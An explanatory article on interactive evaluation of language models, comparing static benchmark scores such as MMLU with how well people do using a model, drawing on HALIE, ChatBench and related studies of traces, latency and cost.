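# Interactive Evaluation of Language Models: Judging a Model Through Its Conversations With People

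## What it means to evaluate a language model interactively

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. People who build, buy or regulate such models need to know how good they are. Evaluators usually give a model a fixed list of questions and score its answers, as in an exam. In an interactive evaluation, people use the model for some purpose, often by talking with it, and evaluators judge the exchange as well as its result.

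MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, includes the question "Before Nixon resigned how many believed he should be removed from office?" The options are 79%, 98%, 33% and 57%. In a typical test, the model receives the question, all four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Software then compares the letter with the answer key, with no further exchange with the model.

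In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) put the same question to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and let them query a model before choosing an answer. The model received only what the worker typed. A worker could copy out the question, ask whether 79 percent was right, or type "Nixon approval rating after watergate", then read the reply and try again. In October 2023 Stanford CRFM, the research centre that hosts the session records, published some of the exchanges. A prompt close to the standard wording had led to a correct answer, but a user who used the word "impeached" got made-up poll results from the same model.

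Most conversations depart from the exam format in ways like these. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 MMLU questions with a chatbot's help. They counted a conversation as mirroring the benchmark if the user's first real prompt was a near-exact rephrasing of the question, the model responded with an answer, and the user submitted that answer. Only 34% of conversations did. The figure would probably be higher if the researchers had not disabled copy and paste. They disabled it because, they reasoned, people with their own questions usually have them in their heads and so have nothing to paste.

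The design yields two scores for the same question. The model-alone score measures how well the model does when given the whole task directly. The user-with-model score measures how well people do on that task with the model's help.

### What static benchmarks do well

MMLU is a static benchmark, a fixed set of inputs on which evaluators score a model's outputs, with no person taking part. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) likens such tests to academic exams. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues for a different kind of evaluation but still credits fixed benchmarks with comparability, aggregation and repeatability. Every model gets the same inputs, thousands of results can be averaged into one figure, and another laboratory can run the test again. Lee and colleagues set the randomness of their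 models to zero for the model-alone runs so that each model gave the same answers every time, but there is no way to remove the variation in how people respond.

Static benchmarks are also cheap. Chang and colleagues collected 118,717 model-alone answers, trying each question about 50 times for each model and prompt format, but only 7,336 conversations. For the main study they recruited 650 people for about 25 minutes each, at $5 plus up to $1.30 in bonuses, so base pay came to $3,250. That is a modest sum, but testing another model requires new participants, whereas a static benchmark only has to be run again.

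A common complaint about fixed benchmarks is that they are increasingly saturated (the best models score near the top) and contaminated (the questions have leaked into training data), as Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interactive Benchmarks*. Harder and fresher questions would deal with both problems, at least for a while, but they still wouldn't test how a model responds to a worker who types only half the question.

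### When an evaluation counts as interactive

Xuan and colleagues describe any evaluation as a procedure E that maps evidence X to judgements Y, or E: X → Y. On a static benchmark, X is usually a set of finished answers. In an interactive evaluation X includes trajectories, meaning the sequence of what the model met, what it did and what happened next, and E has to turn those into judgements. A setting is interactive, on their definition, if three conditions hold:

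- the model works in a loop with something outside itself, such as a tool, a software environment, a user or another model;
- what it meets next depends at least partly on what it did before;
- that dependence matters for the evaluation.

Having several turns is therefore not enough to make an evaluation interactive. MT-Bench, the benchmark introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), has 80 two-turn questions. It remains in use, and *CyclicJudge* (2026) ran five models on it, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each assistant answers the follow-up with its own first reply in view, so an early mistake can spoil the second answer. But the follow-up is written in advance, so an assistant gets the same one whether its first reply was clear or hopelessly confusing.

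The same experiments used MindEval, a benchmark for mental health support with 50 scenarios, each a ten-turn session with a synthetic patient. MindEval counts as interactive if the patient's messages respond to what the model has just written, even though no human takes part.

An example of a multi-turn conversation can easily and unintentionally become a script, in which the user's messages don't depend on the assistant's replies. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (Ding and Tan, 2026) invents a beginner whose program plays no sound. Assistant A makes general remarks about keeping variables consistent, while Assistant B tells the beginner to check that the name of the sound variable matches the one created earlier. When the beginner says they don't understand how to fix it, A repeats its general remarks and B gives steps to follow. A scorer who looks only at correctness might pass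 both assistants, and Ding and Tan are right that B is far more useful to a beginner. But the beginner sends the same second message to both, even though B has already explained what to check. A real beginner talking to B might have found the bug and left, or asked something else. The example therefore shows why later turns matter, but not what a person would have done in them.

Xuan and colleagues also exclude a model's private reasoning, its self-reflection, and tool calls that are only hidden computation. In these cases, nothing outside the model responds to what it does.

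Even with those exclusions, "interactive" covers more than talking to people, and it helps to keep three kinds of study apart.

In some studies, people only read and rate finished outputs. Lee and colleagues call this human evaluation and exclude it from their framework because the reader can't influence what the model produces. Having human judges is therefore not enough to make a study interactive, and a study can still be interactive if a machine does some of the judging. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), for instance, uses a language model to analyze conversations afterwards and help explain why people judged them as they did.

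Other studies have a model operate web pages, operating systems or phone apps, or compete against other models. Yue and colleagues use "interactive" in this sense. In one of their tests, the model reads a short, paradoxical story and has 20 rounds to work out the hidden explanation by asking yes/no questions, which a language model answers as judge. Six models solved none of the 46 puzzles when they had to answer immediately. When they could ask questions, the best of them solved 30.4%. The test is clearly interactive by Xuan and colleagues' definition, and it usefully measures how well a model seeks out information. It doesn't measure whether a person can follow the model's replies, or what the person does with a wrong one.

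Only studies in which people converse with a model, or work with it on a task, can measure that. These are interactive evaluations in the narrower sense. *HAS-Bench* (2026) is a mixed form, with 397 tasks in six domains and settings for how much human participants can do and through which channels. It covers clarification, intervention and the burden of interaction as well as the final outcome.

### Targets, perspectives and criteria

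When a person takes part, evaluators can measure much more than the answer. Lee and colleagues sort the possible measures along three dimensions in a framework called HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation), published in a journal in 2023. They tested it on five tasks with four models that are now long out of date, but the dimensions don't depend on the models.

The target of an evaluation is either the final output or the process that led to it. To study the process, evaluators keep an interaction trace, a time-ordered record of what was on the screen and what the user did. The trace reflects the whole system the user interacts with, which consists of the model, the interface, and the software that builds prompts and displays replies.

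An evaluation's perspective is first-person if the judgement comes from the user who took part in the conversation, and third-party if it comes from an outside rater or an automatic measure.

The criterion is the standard for judging the model, which can be quality or preference. Quality covers things like accuracy and fluency, while preference covers attitudes such as enjoyment or willingness to use the system again. The two can differ even for someone who hasn't used the system. Lee and colleagues give the example of readers who think a story is good but don't like that kind of story.

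Each of the three dimensions has two values, which makes eight combinations. Lee and colleagues draw these as a cube. Each cell below has one of their measures.

| Target | Perspective | Criterion | Example measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | First-person | Preference | How much a crossword player enjoyed working with the model |
| Process | First-person | Quality | How helpful a quiz-taker found the model |
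| Process | Third-party | Preference | Number of queries a crossword player sent |
| Process | Third-party | Quality | Number of queries a quiz-taker needed per question |
| Output | First-person | Preference | How satisfied a writer was with their own metaphors |
| Output | First-person | Quality | Whether the user thought a summary was consistent with the document |
| Output | Third-party | Preference | How interesting an outsider found a metaphor |
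| Output | Third-party | Quality | Share of quiz questions answered correctly |

A static benchmark fills only the bottom row. It has no user, so there is no first-person view or process of use to record, and its answer key can only measure quality. People who rate finished outputs can also fill the row above by reporting which ones they like, but their study still isn't interactive. The cube therefore sorts measures, and an evaluator still needs Xuan and colleagues' test to decide whether the evidence came from an interaction.

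HALIE has no data for the row on outsiders' preferences about outputs. Lee and colleagues include the interestingness of metaphors in their overview of measures, but it is missing from their full list and from their results.

### Measures that fit in two places

Several other measures turn out to be hard to place, and the trouble is instructive for anyone who wants to use the cube.

Edit distance is hard to classify as a first-person or third-party metric. In HALIE's summarization task, users corrected summaries that a model had drafted, and edit distance counted the word changes between the draft and the corrected version. Lee and colleagues list it as third-party in their tables but call it first-person in their text. By their definition the tables seem right, since a program does the counting and nobody asks the user for an opinion. But evaluators care about edit distance as a proxy for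 the user's opinion of the draft, and it is a noisy one because a bored user can leave a bad summary uncorrected.

Lee and colleagues count helpfulness as an aspect of quality, and they say that quality measures tend to be objective. Yet they measured it by asking users to rate the model's helpfulness on a five-point scale, which looks a lot like asking about an attitude. The best defence of their choice is probably that a helpfulness rating is a claim that the work went better with the model than it would have without it. Such a claim can be wrong, but it's hard to see how someone could be wrong in the same way about having enjoyed a puzzle. Lee and colleagues found that their crossword players did sometimes overrate the help they got.

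Even measures in the same cell can give different results. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had participants ranging from undergraduates to professors work on proofs with three models and rate every reply from 0 to 6, once for mathematical correctness and once for helpfulness. In HALIE's terms, both are first-person judgements of quality. The ratings mostly rose and fell together, but one reply from GPT-4 got 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness. It was full of errors, but it contained the structure of a correct proof and a theorem the participant could use. Other replies were entirely correct but not much help, for instance because they were too long. An evaluator who reports only "quality as judged by users" would miss these differences between correctness and helpfulness.

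HALIE also classifies ease of use in two ways, as a preference in its overview and as a quality in the full list. The number of queries is the most awkward case because its meaning reverses between tasks. In the quiz, Lee and colleagues treat queries as effort, so fewer is better. In the crosswords, they treat them as a sign that the player wants to engage with the model, so more is better. Both readings are reasonable, but the count alone can't distinguish a player who is having fun from one who is stuck and keeps rephrasing the same clue. Some of the heaviest users in the crossword study were rewording their prompts to get more helpful replies. An evaluator would have to read the traces or ask the players to tell enjoyment from frustration.

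## Deciding whether a static benchmark is enough

An evaluator who already has a model-alone score has to decide whether to also pay for a study with people. If the score reliably predicts how well people do with the model's help, there's little reason to. ChatBench tests this fairly directly, because Chang and colleagues used the same questions to measure how well the model did alone, how well people did with its help, and how well people did without any help.

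### How ChatBench measured both scores

The questions came from five MMLU subjects: 228 from elementary, high school and college mathematics, 84 from conceptual physics, and 84 from Moral Scenarios, which asks whether a character in a short story did something clearly wrong. Each participant worked on mathematics, physics or morals, and used either GPT-4o, at the time a strong model from OpenAI, or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller one from Meta. Participants answered three questions on their own, then nine more with the chatbot, without knowing which model it was.

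Chang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions for those nine questions. In the direct condition, participants could use the chatbot straight away. In the answer-first condition, they had to give their own answer before using the chatbot, and could then change it. The answer-first condition allows a comparison of the same person's answers to the same question before and after using the chatbot. But someone who has already struggled with a problem may use a chatbot differently from someone who goes straight to it, so the study included both conditions. The dataset includes two pilots, but the results below come only from the main study.

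They also measured the model-alone score in more than one way. Letter-only prompting uses the typical MMLU format, with five solved examples added. With free-text prompting, the model gets the question and the four options without instructions and can reply at any length. GPT-4o then extracts the answer. Free text is much closer to ordinary use, mainly because the model can work through a problem before answering.

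The table gives the percentage of correct answers. People's unaided scores differ between the two models because each model had its own group of participants.

| Subject | Model | People alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People with model, direct | People with model, answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | GPT-4o | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 | 90 |
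| High school mathematics | GPT-4o | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 | 73 |
| College mathematics | GPT-4o | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 | 52 |
| Conceptual physics | GPT-4o | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 | 84 |
| Moral Scenarios | GPT-4o | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 78 |
| Elementary mathematics | Llama-3.1-8b | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 | 90 |
| High school mathematics | Llama-3.1-8b | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
| College mathematics | Llama-3.1-8b | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
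| Conceptual physics | Llama-3.1-8b | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 | 73 |
| Moral Scenarios | Llama-3.1-8b | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 | 74 |

### How badly the model-alone score predicts

On average, letter-only scores missed the user-with-model score by 21 percentage points and free-text scores missed it by 10.

People using GPT-4o scored below the model's own free-text score in every subject except Moral Scenarios. In high school mathematics they got 70% or 73%, against 85% for the model alone. The chatbot still clearly helped, since people got only 41% unaided. There was no such drop with Llama-3.1-8b. In mathematics, people who used it did about as well as the model alone. On Moral Scenarios they did far better than the model, but this doesn't show that the model helped, because people did slightly better without it (a difference that could be chance).

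Chang and colleagues also compared the scores question by question. If people mostly fail the questions that the model itself fails, the correlation between the two scores should be close to 1. It was 0.45 in the direct condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition.

Some of that shortfall must be noise, because only a handful of people answered each question with a given model. To find out how much, they ran a simulation that assumed people with the model were exactly as accurate as the model alone. If the model alone gets a question right with probability p, and n people answer it with the model's help, then the number of right answers x follows a binomial distribution, x ~ Binomial(n, p), and the user-with-model score is x/n. They drew a score for every question, correlated the scores with p, and repeated this 100 times. The correlations were between 0.88 and 0.94, so noise explains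 only a small part of the shortfall.

Knowing how hard people find a question on their own helps a little in predicting how well they will do with the model. When Chang and colleagues predicted the user-with-model score from both the model-alone and user-alone scores, the correlation rose to 0.63 in the direct condition and 0.55 in the answer-first condition.

People's unaided scores aren't a great guide to how well each of them will do with a chatbot either. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalyzed the ChatBench data with a statistical model that separately estimates each person's ability alone and with a chatbot. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34. That figure is probably too low, because the correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, and whose unaided ability is therefore easier to measure. Even so,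 an employer can't assume that the staff who know the most will do best with a chatbot.

### What happens in the conversations

Only about a third of the conversations resembled the benchmark, and the rest help explain where the points went. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model got right in every free-text attempt but that a user got wrong with its help. There were over 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, and it gave the right answer in just 36% of them. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. (Another copy of GPT-4o did the sorting, so the percentages are approximate.)

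So these people had often asked a related but different question, for instance leaving out information that a mathematics problem depended on, and most of them weren't ignoring good advice.

Conversation sometimes helped the model too. Chang and colleagues picked out cases in which a user correctly answered a question that the model alone almost never solved. The model had given the right answer in nearly half of these conversations, so the way the user asked probably made a difference. With GPT-4o, users scored below the free-text score on 57% of questions and above it on 15%. With Llama-3.1-8b, they scored below it on 39% and above it on 44%.

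In the answer-first condition, people using the chatbot corrected 54% of the answers they had got wrong alone and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Someone who gets 55 out of 100 questions right alone, roughly the average in this study, would gain about 24 right answers and lose 5 or 6, for a total of about 74. At the same rates, someone who gets 84 right alone would have no net gain. The rates are surely different for someone that good, but even a high model-alone score can't show how many right answers people lose by using the chatbot.

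### Choosing between a costly and a cheap model

Across the five subjects, GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by an average of 25 points in free text. When people used the models, the gap fell to 9 points in the direct condition and 5 in answer-first. GPT-4o did worse with people than alone, while Llama-3.1-8b did somewhat better, partly because users caught more of its mistakes.

This matters a lot to anyone who pays for a model. If the better model costs an extra d per question and raises the share of right answers by g, each additional right answer costs d/g. Suppose d is 2 cents (an invented price, since only the ratios matter here). Based on the free-text benchmark, an additional right answer costs 2/0.25 = 8 cents. With people, it costs 2/0.09, or about 22 cents, in the direct condition and 2/0.05 = 40 cents in answer-first. A company that values a right answer at 20 cents would buy the better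 model because of the benchmark and lose money on it, though one that values a right answer at several dollars should probably still buy it.

The averages hide some large differences between subjects. In physics, the better model still led by 17 points in the direct condition and 11 in answer-first. In elementary mathematics, it led by 6 points in the direct condition and had no lead in answer-first. A physics tutoring service would therefore have much more reason to pay for the better model than an elementary mathematics service would.

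The estimates are also rough. The standard errors that Chang and colleagues report imply a margin of about five or six points on either side of each average gap. The 5-point gap might be 10 points or zero, and if it is zero, there is no benefit in paying more for the better model. But even the top of either range is well below 25 points, so chance is unlikely to explain why the gap shrank.

Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, studied a task closer to office work. They had 112 people answer nine questions about a flight manual of over 400 pages, using an assistant that looks up passages in the manual and passes them to a model. The model had 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and their count is a rough guide to what it costs to run. At all three sizes, people using the assistant did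 better than the assistant did when given the questions directly. Participants also rated the small and large models about equally for usability and satisfaction.

That is encouraging for anyone who hopes a small model will be enough. However, participants could also look up the answer in the manual themselves, so some of their advantage over the assistant may not have come from the conversation.

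### How much depends on the study's design

On average, half of the 21-point error was due to bad prompting, since it disappears when the model can answer in free text. But the per-subject scores show that all of this improvement came from Llama-3.1-8b, whose error fell from about 30 points to about 8. GPT-4o's error hardly changed, at about 12 points with either format, though its scores were mostly too low with letter-only prompting and mostly too high with free text. It's hard to see how an evaluator could have known in advance that better prompting would reduce the error for only one of the models.

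The answer format used to test GPT-4o alone can reverse the conclusion about whether people improve on its performance. Riedl and Weidmann report that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, which they put at 71%. That figure matches the ChatBench scores for GPT-4o when it had to answer with a single letter. When it answered the same questions in free text, it averaged about 87%, higher than the average of about 78% for people with GPT-4o.

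A more serious worry is that participants were answering questions that weren't their own. Chang and colleagues paid them 10 cents for each right answer to make them care a little more. In pilots, the bonus raised accuracy by about 3 points, which suggests that the results don't depend heavily on motivation, though 10 cents is a small incentive.

People with their own questions differ in other ways. They know the background and can tell when a reply misses the point, which should help. But they don't have a complete problem and four possible answers in front of them, so their prompts could easily be vaguer than those in the study. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

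Some users, such as a student with a homework sheet, have the full question and can paste it in. Chang and colleagues suggest the free-text score as an estimate for these users. That seems right, at least for those who accept the first answer.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b are long out of date, and a better model might ask for a missing number where an older one would guess. Whether the gap has narrowed with 2026 models is still an open question. The closest evidence comes from mid-2025 models, for which the gap was often still wide.

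Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little background in biology access to several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On a test of molecular biology, these novices scored 25%, while models alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical research skills, the novices scored 42% and the models about 60%. On a test about human pathogens, the novices and the average model both scored 41%.

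The novices scored 28% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, while the best model scored 21%. This result deserves less weight than the others because a few participants had found some of the questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data for this exam early. Only ten people took these tests, though each answered questions over two months.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides less direct evidence. In this randomized trial, novices worked in a physical laboratory, and those who used models more did no better than those who used them less. Of the participants with access to models, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. The paper suggests that benchmarks may overestimate how useful models are to untrained people. This fits with ChatBench, but the trial can't test the prediction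 because a language model can't do the laboratory work alone, so there is no model-alone score to compare.

For models from 2026, there is evidence of a smaller gap that doesn't involve users. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares seven systems, including GPT 5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same benchmarks through the API (the connection programmers use) and through the chatbot interface the public uses. All seven scored lower in the chatbot, by 1.9 to 4.6 points.

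That can be enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores. Gemini 3 Flash in its fast mode scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 through the API (90.4% against 89.7%) but lower in the chatbot (86.1% against 87.3%).

There is also some reason to expect the gap to last. When a model is nearly perfect alone, people using it can at best match it. GPT-4o alone scored 99% on elementary mathematics, while people using it scored 92% or 90%. To close that gap, a model has to make up for what people leave out of their questions, and a higher score on complete questions doesn't show that it can. An Oxford medical trial, covered in a later section, found a far wider gap when people had to describe a patient's symptoms in their own words.

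### Benchmarks and users' preferences

Besides accuracy, a benchmark might predict which system people prefer. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 484 people speak requests to six systems that take in speech and reply in text. For each request, the participant read replies from two systems and picked the better one or declared a tie, which produced 7,500 votes. None of the 20 static benchmarks examined had a rank correlation above 0.49 with users' preferences, and a combination of benchmarks explained only 30% of the variation in votes.

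*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites this result as a reason to make benchmarks more like real use. That advice is sensible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the study compared only six systems and could easily have missed a fairly strong correlation. Each vote was also on a single reply, so the study doesn't show how the systems perform in longer conversations.

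The benchmarks may have tested the wrong things. Several measured how well a model recognized a speaker's emotion, accent or age, but in 77% of uses, people spoke mainly because it was quicker than typing. The system they liked best transcribed their speech and passed the text to a small Llama model, so the model had no access to their tone of voice.

The same paper contains evidence in favour of static benchmarks. Li and colleagues note that popular text benchmarks, including MMLU, correlate above 0.8 with the results of evaluations in which users compare models. This is consistent with ChatBench, because a high correlation across models mainly shows that a benchmark ranks them in about the right order. MMLU also ranked the models correctly in ChatBench, where people with GPT-4o did at least as well as people with Llama-3.1-8b in every subject and both conditions. However, MMLU scores did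 not accurately predict the size of the gap between the two groups.

### Whether a ready-made interactive benchmark will do

An evaluator who isn't satisfied with a static benchmark might look for an existing interactive one, and there are many more of these than there used to be. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) surveyed 14,767 papers that introduced or updated benchmarks. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share with some form of interaction rose from 9.5% to 28.2%, while the share with a fixed collection of tasks stayed at about 95%. A quarter of the 2026 papers had both, which is possible because a fixed task can still start an open-ended exchange, as it does in ChatBench.

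Most of the new interaction probably doesn't involve people. Wang also counts feedback from tools and software environments as interaction, and the share of papers that test agents (models that take actions with tools) rose at a similar pace, from 9.0% to 28.3%. Over the same period, the share that used human judges fell from 9.8% to 4.7%.

A language model assigned all these labels, and Wang didn't measure their accuracy. But Wang calculates that interaction would still have become more common if 5% of each year's labels were wrong. Someone who wants to know how well people will do with a model will therefore often have to run the study themselves.

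### A rule for stopping at the static benchmark

A static benchmark is enough if the model will receive complete tasks like those in the benchmark and nobody will have a conversation with it, as with software that sorts incoming emails. The evaluator should still test the model with the prompt and interface it will have in practice, because both can greatly change the score.

A static benchmark can also be enough for choosing between two models that people will talk to, as long as it covers what they will ask about. The evaluator should use free-text scores and make the decision twice, once with the full gap between the models and once with a fifth of it, to see whether it changes. In ChatBench, the larger of the two reductions in the gap was from 25 points to 5, so a fifth is fairly cautious, although it comes from a single pair of old models.

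If the choice is the same both times, the benchmark is probably enough. In the example above, the choice changes for the company that values a right answer at 20 cents, because the better model looks worthwhile at 8 cents per additional right answer but not at 40. That company should test both models with its own users, unless the study would cost more than a wrong choice. Simulated users may eventually make such studies cheaper. A later section discusses one that Chang and colleagues trained on the conversations from their study.

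If the decision depends on how accurate users will be, or how often the model will lead them to abandon a right answer, the evaluator needs a study with people even when one model is far ahead on the benchmark.

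## Defining the task and recording the interaction

An evaluator planning a study with people has to decide what participants will do, what they will see and when they can stop. Even a small rule can affect what the results mean. In HALIE's chat task, participants could finish only after more than ten turns or 250 words. This prevented very short conversations, but it also made conversation length a poor sign of interest. Lee and colleagues recommend running small pilots first if nobody yet knows how people will use a model for the task.

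They also provide a formal model for describing the system that participants use. This model includes what the software does that users can't see, which even a demonstration often leaves unclear.

### States, actions and transitions

The formal model uses terms from Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions. At step t, the system is in a state s_t, which contains all the information about the interaction that the system needs at that point. Most of this is text on the screen, but some can be hidden. In HALIE's summarization task, for example, the software kept each user's earlier corrected summaries without displaying them.

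The user then takes an action a_t, such as pressing a key or clicking a button, and a transition function produces the next state:

s_{t+1} = Transition(s_t, a_t)

If the user edits some text, the function just updates the text. If the user fills out a survey, it stores the answers. If the user asks for the model's help, it goes through three steps:

1. CreatePrompt builds a prompt from the current state: p = CreatePrompt(s_t).
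2. QueryLM sends the prompt to the model and gets back one or more replies: c = QueryLM(p).
3. ShowCompletions puts the replies on the screen, which gives the next state: s_{t+1} = ShowCompletions(s_t, c).

This repeats until the user does something that ends the interaction. The interaction trace is the list of states and actions, [(s_1, a_1), (s_2, a_2), ...].

### A trace for one quiz question

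Before HALIE's quiz, workers saw an example question about which word is another name for the camelopard: circus, giraffe, cantaloupe or oasis. The instructions included sample prompts with the model's replies, and the table below arranges two of them into a trace that a worker might have produced. The table shows typing a whole prompt as one action, although the real system handles each keypress separately. The question and its options stay on the screen throughout.

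| Step | Input box | Reply on screen | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | None | Types "What is another name for the camelopard?" |
| 2 | The question | None | Clicks "generate" |
| 3 | The question | "The camelopard is a cross between a camel and a leopard" | Types "Circus, Giraffe, Cantaloupe, Oasis. Another name for camelopard is" instead |
| 4 | The options and unfinished sentence | Same as before | Clicks "generate" |
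| 5 | The options and unfinished sentence | "giraffe", with a remark about giraffes' height | Selects giraffe |
| 6 | The options and unfinished sentence | Same as before | Clicks "next" |

The model runs only twice, after steps 2 and 4. An evaluator can see from the trace that the worker made two queries and got the answer right. But the trace would look the same if the worker had already known the answer and only wanted to check it.

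### How the prompt builder and display affect the result

In the quiz, CreatePrompt used only the text in the input box as the prompt. The study therefore tested both how well people could ask a model questions and how well the model could answer them.

If CreatePrompt had added the question and options to every prompt, the worker's first click would probably have produced the right answer. The study would then mainly have tested whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Adding the earlier prompts and replies instead would have let the worker ask "Are you sure?", so the study would also have tested how the model handles follow-up questions.

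A mismatch between the prompt builder and the display can mislead participants. HALIE's crossword players saw their whole chat history, but the software sent the model only their latest message. If a player gave a clue and then asked for a shorter word, the model received the request without the clue. An evaluator who read only the chat might blame the model for a limitation of the software.

QueryLM used a temperature of 0.5 for the workers, which makes replies vary somewhat, whereas the model-alone runs used a temperature of zero. Some of the difference between the two scores could come from this setting rather than from the workers.

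The quiz displayed one reply at a time. According to Stanford CRFM, several HALIE users learned to repeat a query and treat matching replies as a sign of accuracy. If the display had shown five replies at once, they could have made the same check with one query, and the query count would have fallen without any improvement in the model.

The number of replies shown can also favour one model over another. Lee and colleagues generated five replies from each of two models to a user who mentions having a cat. All five replies from TextDavinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, were requests for the cat's name. Davinci, a version without that training, produced five different replies, including "This sentence is false." Showing all five could let the user benefit from Davinci's variety, but a nonsensical reply does more harm when it is the only one shown.

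For reasons like these, Xuan and colleagues argue that an evaluation should name the model and also specify the surrounding software, what the system can see and do, and the rules for stopping and resetting.

### Response delay

HALIE's formal model gives the order of events but not their timing, so an evaluator should add timestamps to the trace. The most useful ones probably mark when the user sends a prompt, when the reply starts to appear and when it ends.

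The four models in HALIE took 0.12 to 0.48 seconds on average to reply, and Lee and colleagues found no significant preference for the faster ones. However, they had excluded some models as too slow, for instance 50 times slower than Davinci, which would be about 18 seconds per reply.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people use GPT-4o, each with a fixed delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the start of every reply. Waits that long are now realistic for models that reason before answering. The length of the delay had no detectable effect on logged behaviour, such as how often people sent prompts. But people who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds. Participants often took a delay as a sign that the model was deliberating, though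 long waits sometimes made them frustrated or doubtful about its reliability.

Spoken conversation may be different. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants favoured a virtual character that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked one that took 6.5 seconds. If delay hadn't mattered, we would expect 18 in each case. People may expect quicker replies in speech, but these participants could also compare characters with different delays, which Tan and colleagues' participants couldn't, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to speech.

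An evaluator comparing models should hold back the faster replies so that all the models have the same delay, as Tan and colleagues' software does. But the evaluator should keep the real delays when comparing the systems that users will get. In either case, the evaluator should record waiting time separately from working time. HALIE's workers sent TextDavinci an average of 1.78 queries per question, so a 20-second delay per query would have added about 36 seconds to each question.

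### Choosing between the output and the process

If the evaluation is only about whether people get the right result, the final output may be a sufficient target. If it is also about how much work the system saves, or whether people notice its mistakes, the evaluator needs process measures. These are common ones:

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the task takes with the system | Whether the person was reading, thinking, waiting or doing something else |
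| Number of queries | How often the person turned to the model | Whether they were stuck, checking an answer or enjoying themselves |
| Edits | How much of an accepted suggestion the person changed | How bad the rejected suggestions were, or whether the unchanged text was good |
| Acceptance of suggestions | How often the person was willing to use what the model offered | Whether the suggestion was correct, or better than what they would have written |
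| Recovery from error | How often a good result follows a wrong reply | Whether the person recovered because of the model or because of their own knowledge |

A high number of queries means opposite things in HALIE's quiz and its crosswords, and the number also depends on the type of task. Tan and colleagues found that people sent more prompts when creating something, such as a slogan, than when seeking advice.

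People sometimes rephrase a prompt to build on a good result, so an evaluator who counts only queries that closely resemble the previous one can still mistake successes for failures. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) found that when a prompt happened to produce an unusually good result, people wrote a longer next prompt that stayed closer to it. To tell whether the earlier prompt failed, an evaluator has to look at the reply between the two prompts.

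Recovery is harder to measure because the evaluator has to know which replies were wrong. That is easy in a quiz with an answer key but much harder in open-ended work. Stanford CRFM reports that some HALIE users stopped using the model after an error, others ignored the error and still called the model helpful, and others changed how they used it. Xuan and colleagues recommend deliberately causing a failure and checking whether the system repairs it. Every system then has the same error to recover from, and none gets credit for merely claiming to be careful.

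### The question-answering study

Lee and colleagues ran their quiz in spring 2022 with 342 crowd workers. It had 30 MMLU questions, six each on global facts, nutrition, US foreign policy, college chemistry and miscellaneous topics. Each worker answered ten questions, five with one of four models and five alone. The models were TextDavinci, Davinci, TextBabbage (a smaller version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions) and Jumbo (an AI21 Labs model without that training). These models are old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

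Workers answered 69% of questions correctly with TextDavinci, 54% with Jumbo, 52% with TextBabbage and 48% with Davinci. They made 1.78 queries per question with TextDavinci and 2.66 with Davinci. People using a model generally did better than that model alone. ChatBench later found a result closer to this for Llama-3.1-8b than for GPT-4o.

Lee and colleagues highlight two cases in which the model-alone ranking was misleading. In nutrition, TextBabbage performed worst on its own but tied with TextDavinci for best when people used it. In US foreign policy, Davinci performed best on its own and Jumbo worst, but people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci.

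Six questions per subject are too few to conclude much from these reversals. When a model answers six questions once each, a single question changes its score by 17 points. If the six questions are a random sample of a subject and the model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/6), or about 20 points when p is 0.5.

The scores with people are less noisy, because about 14 workers had each model available for each question (342 × 5 assisted answers, divided among 4 models and 30 questions). But the workers all answered the same six questions per subject. Four models make six pairs, so there were 30 chances to find a reversal across the five subjects. A few could easily occur by chance, and Lee and colleagues say that such results were in the minority.

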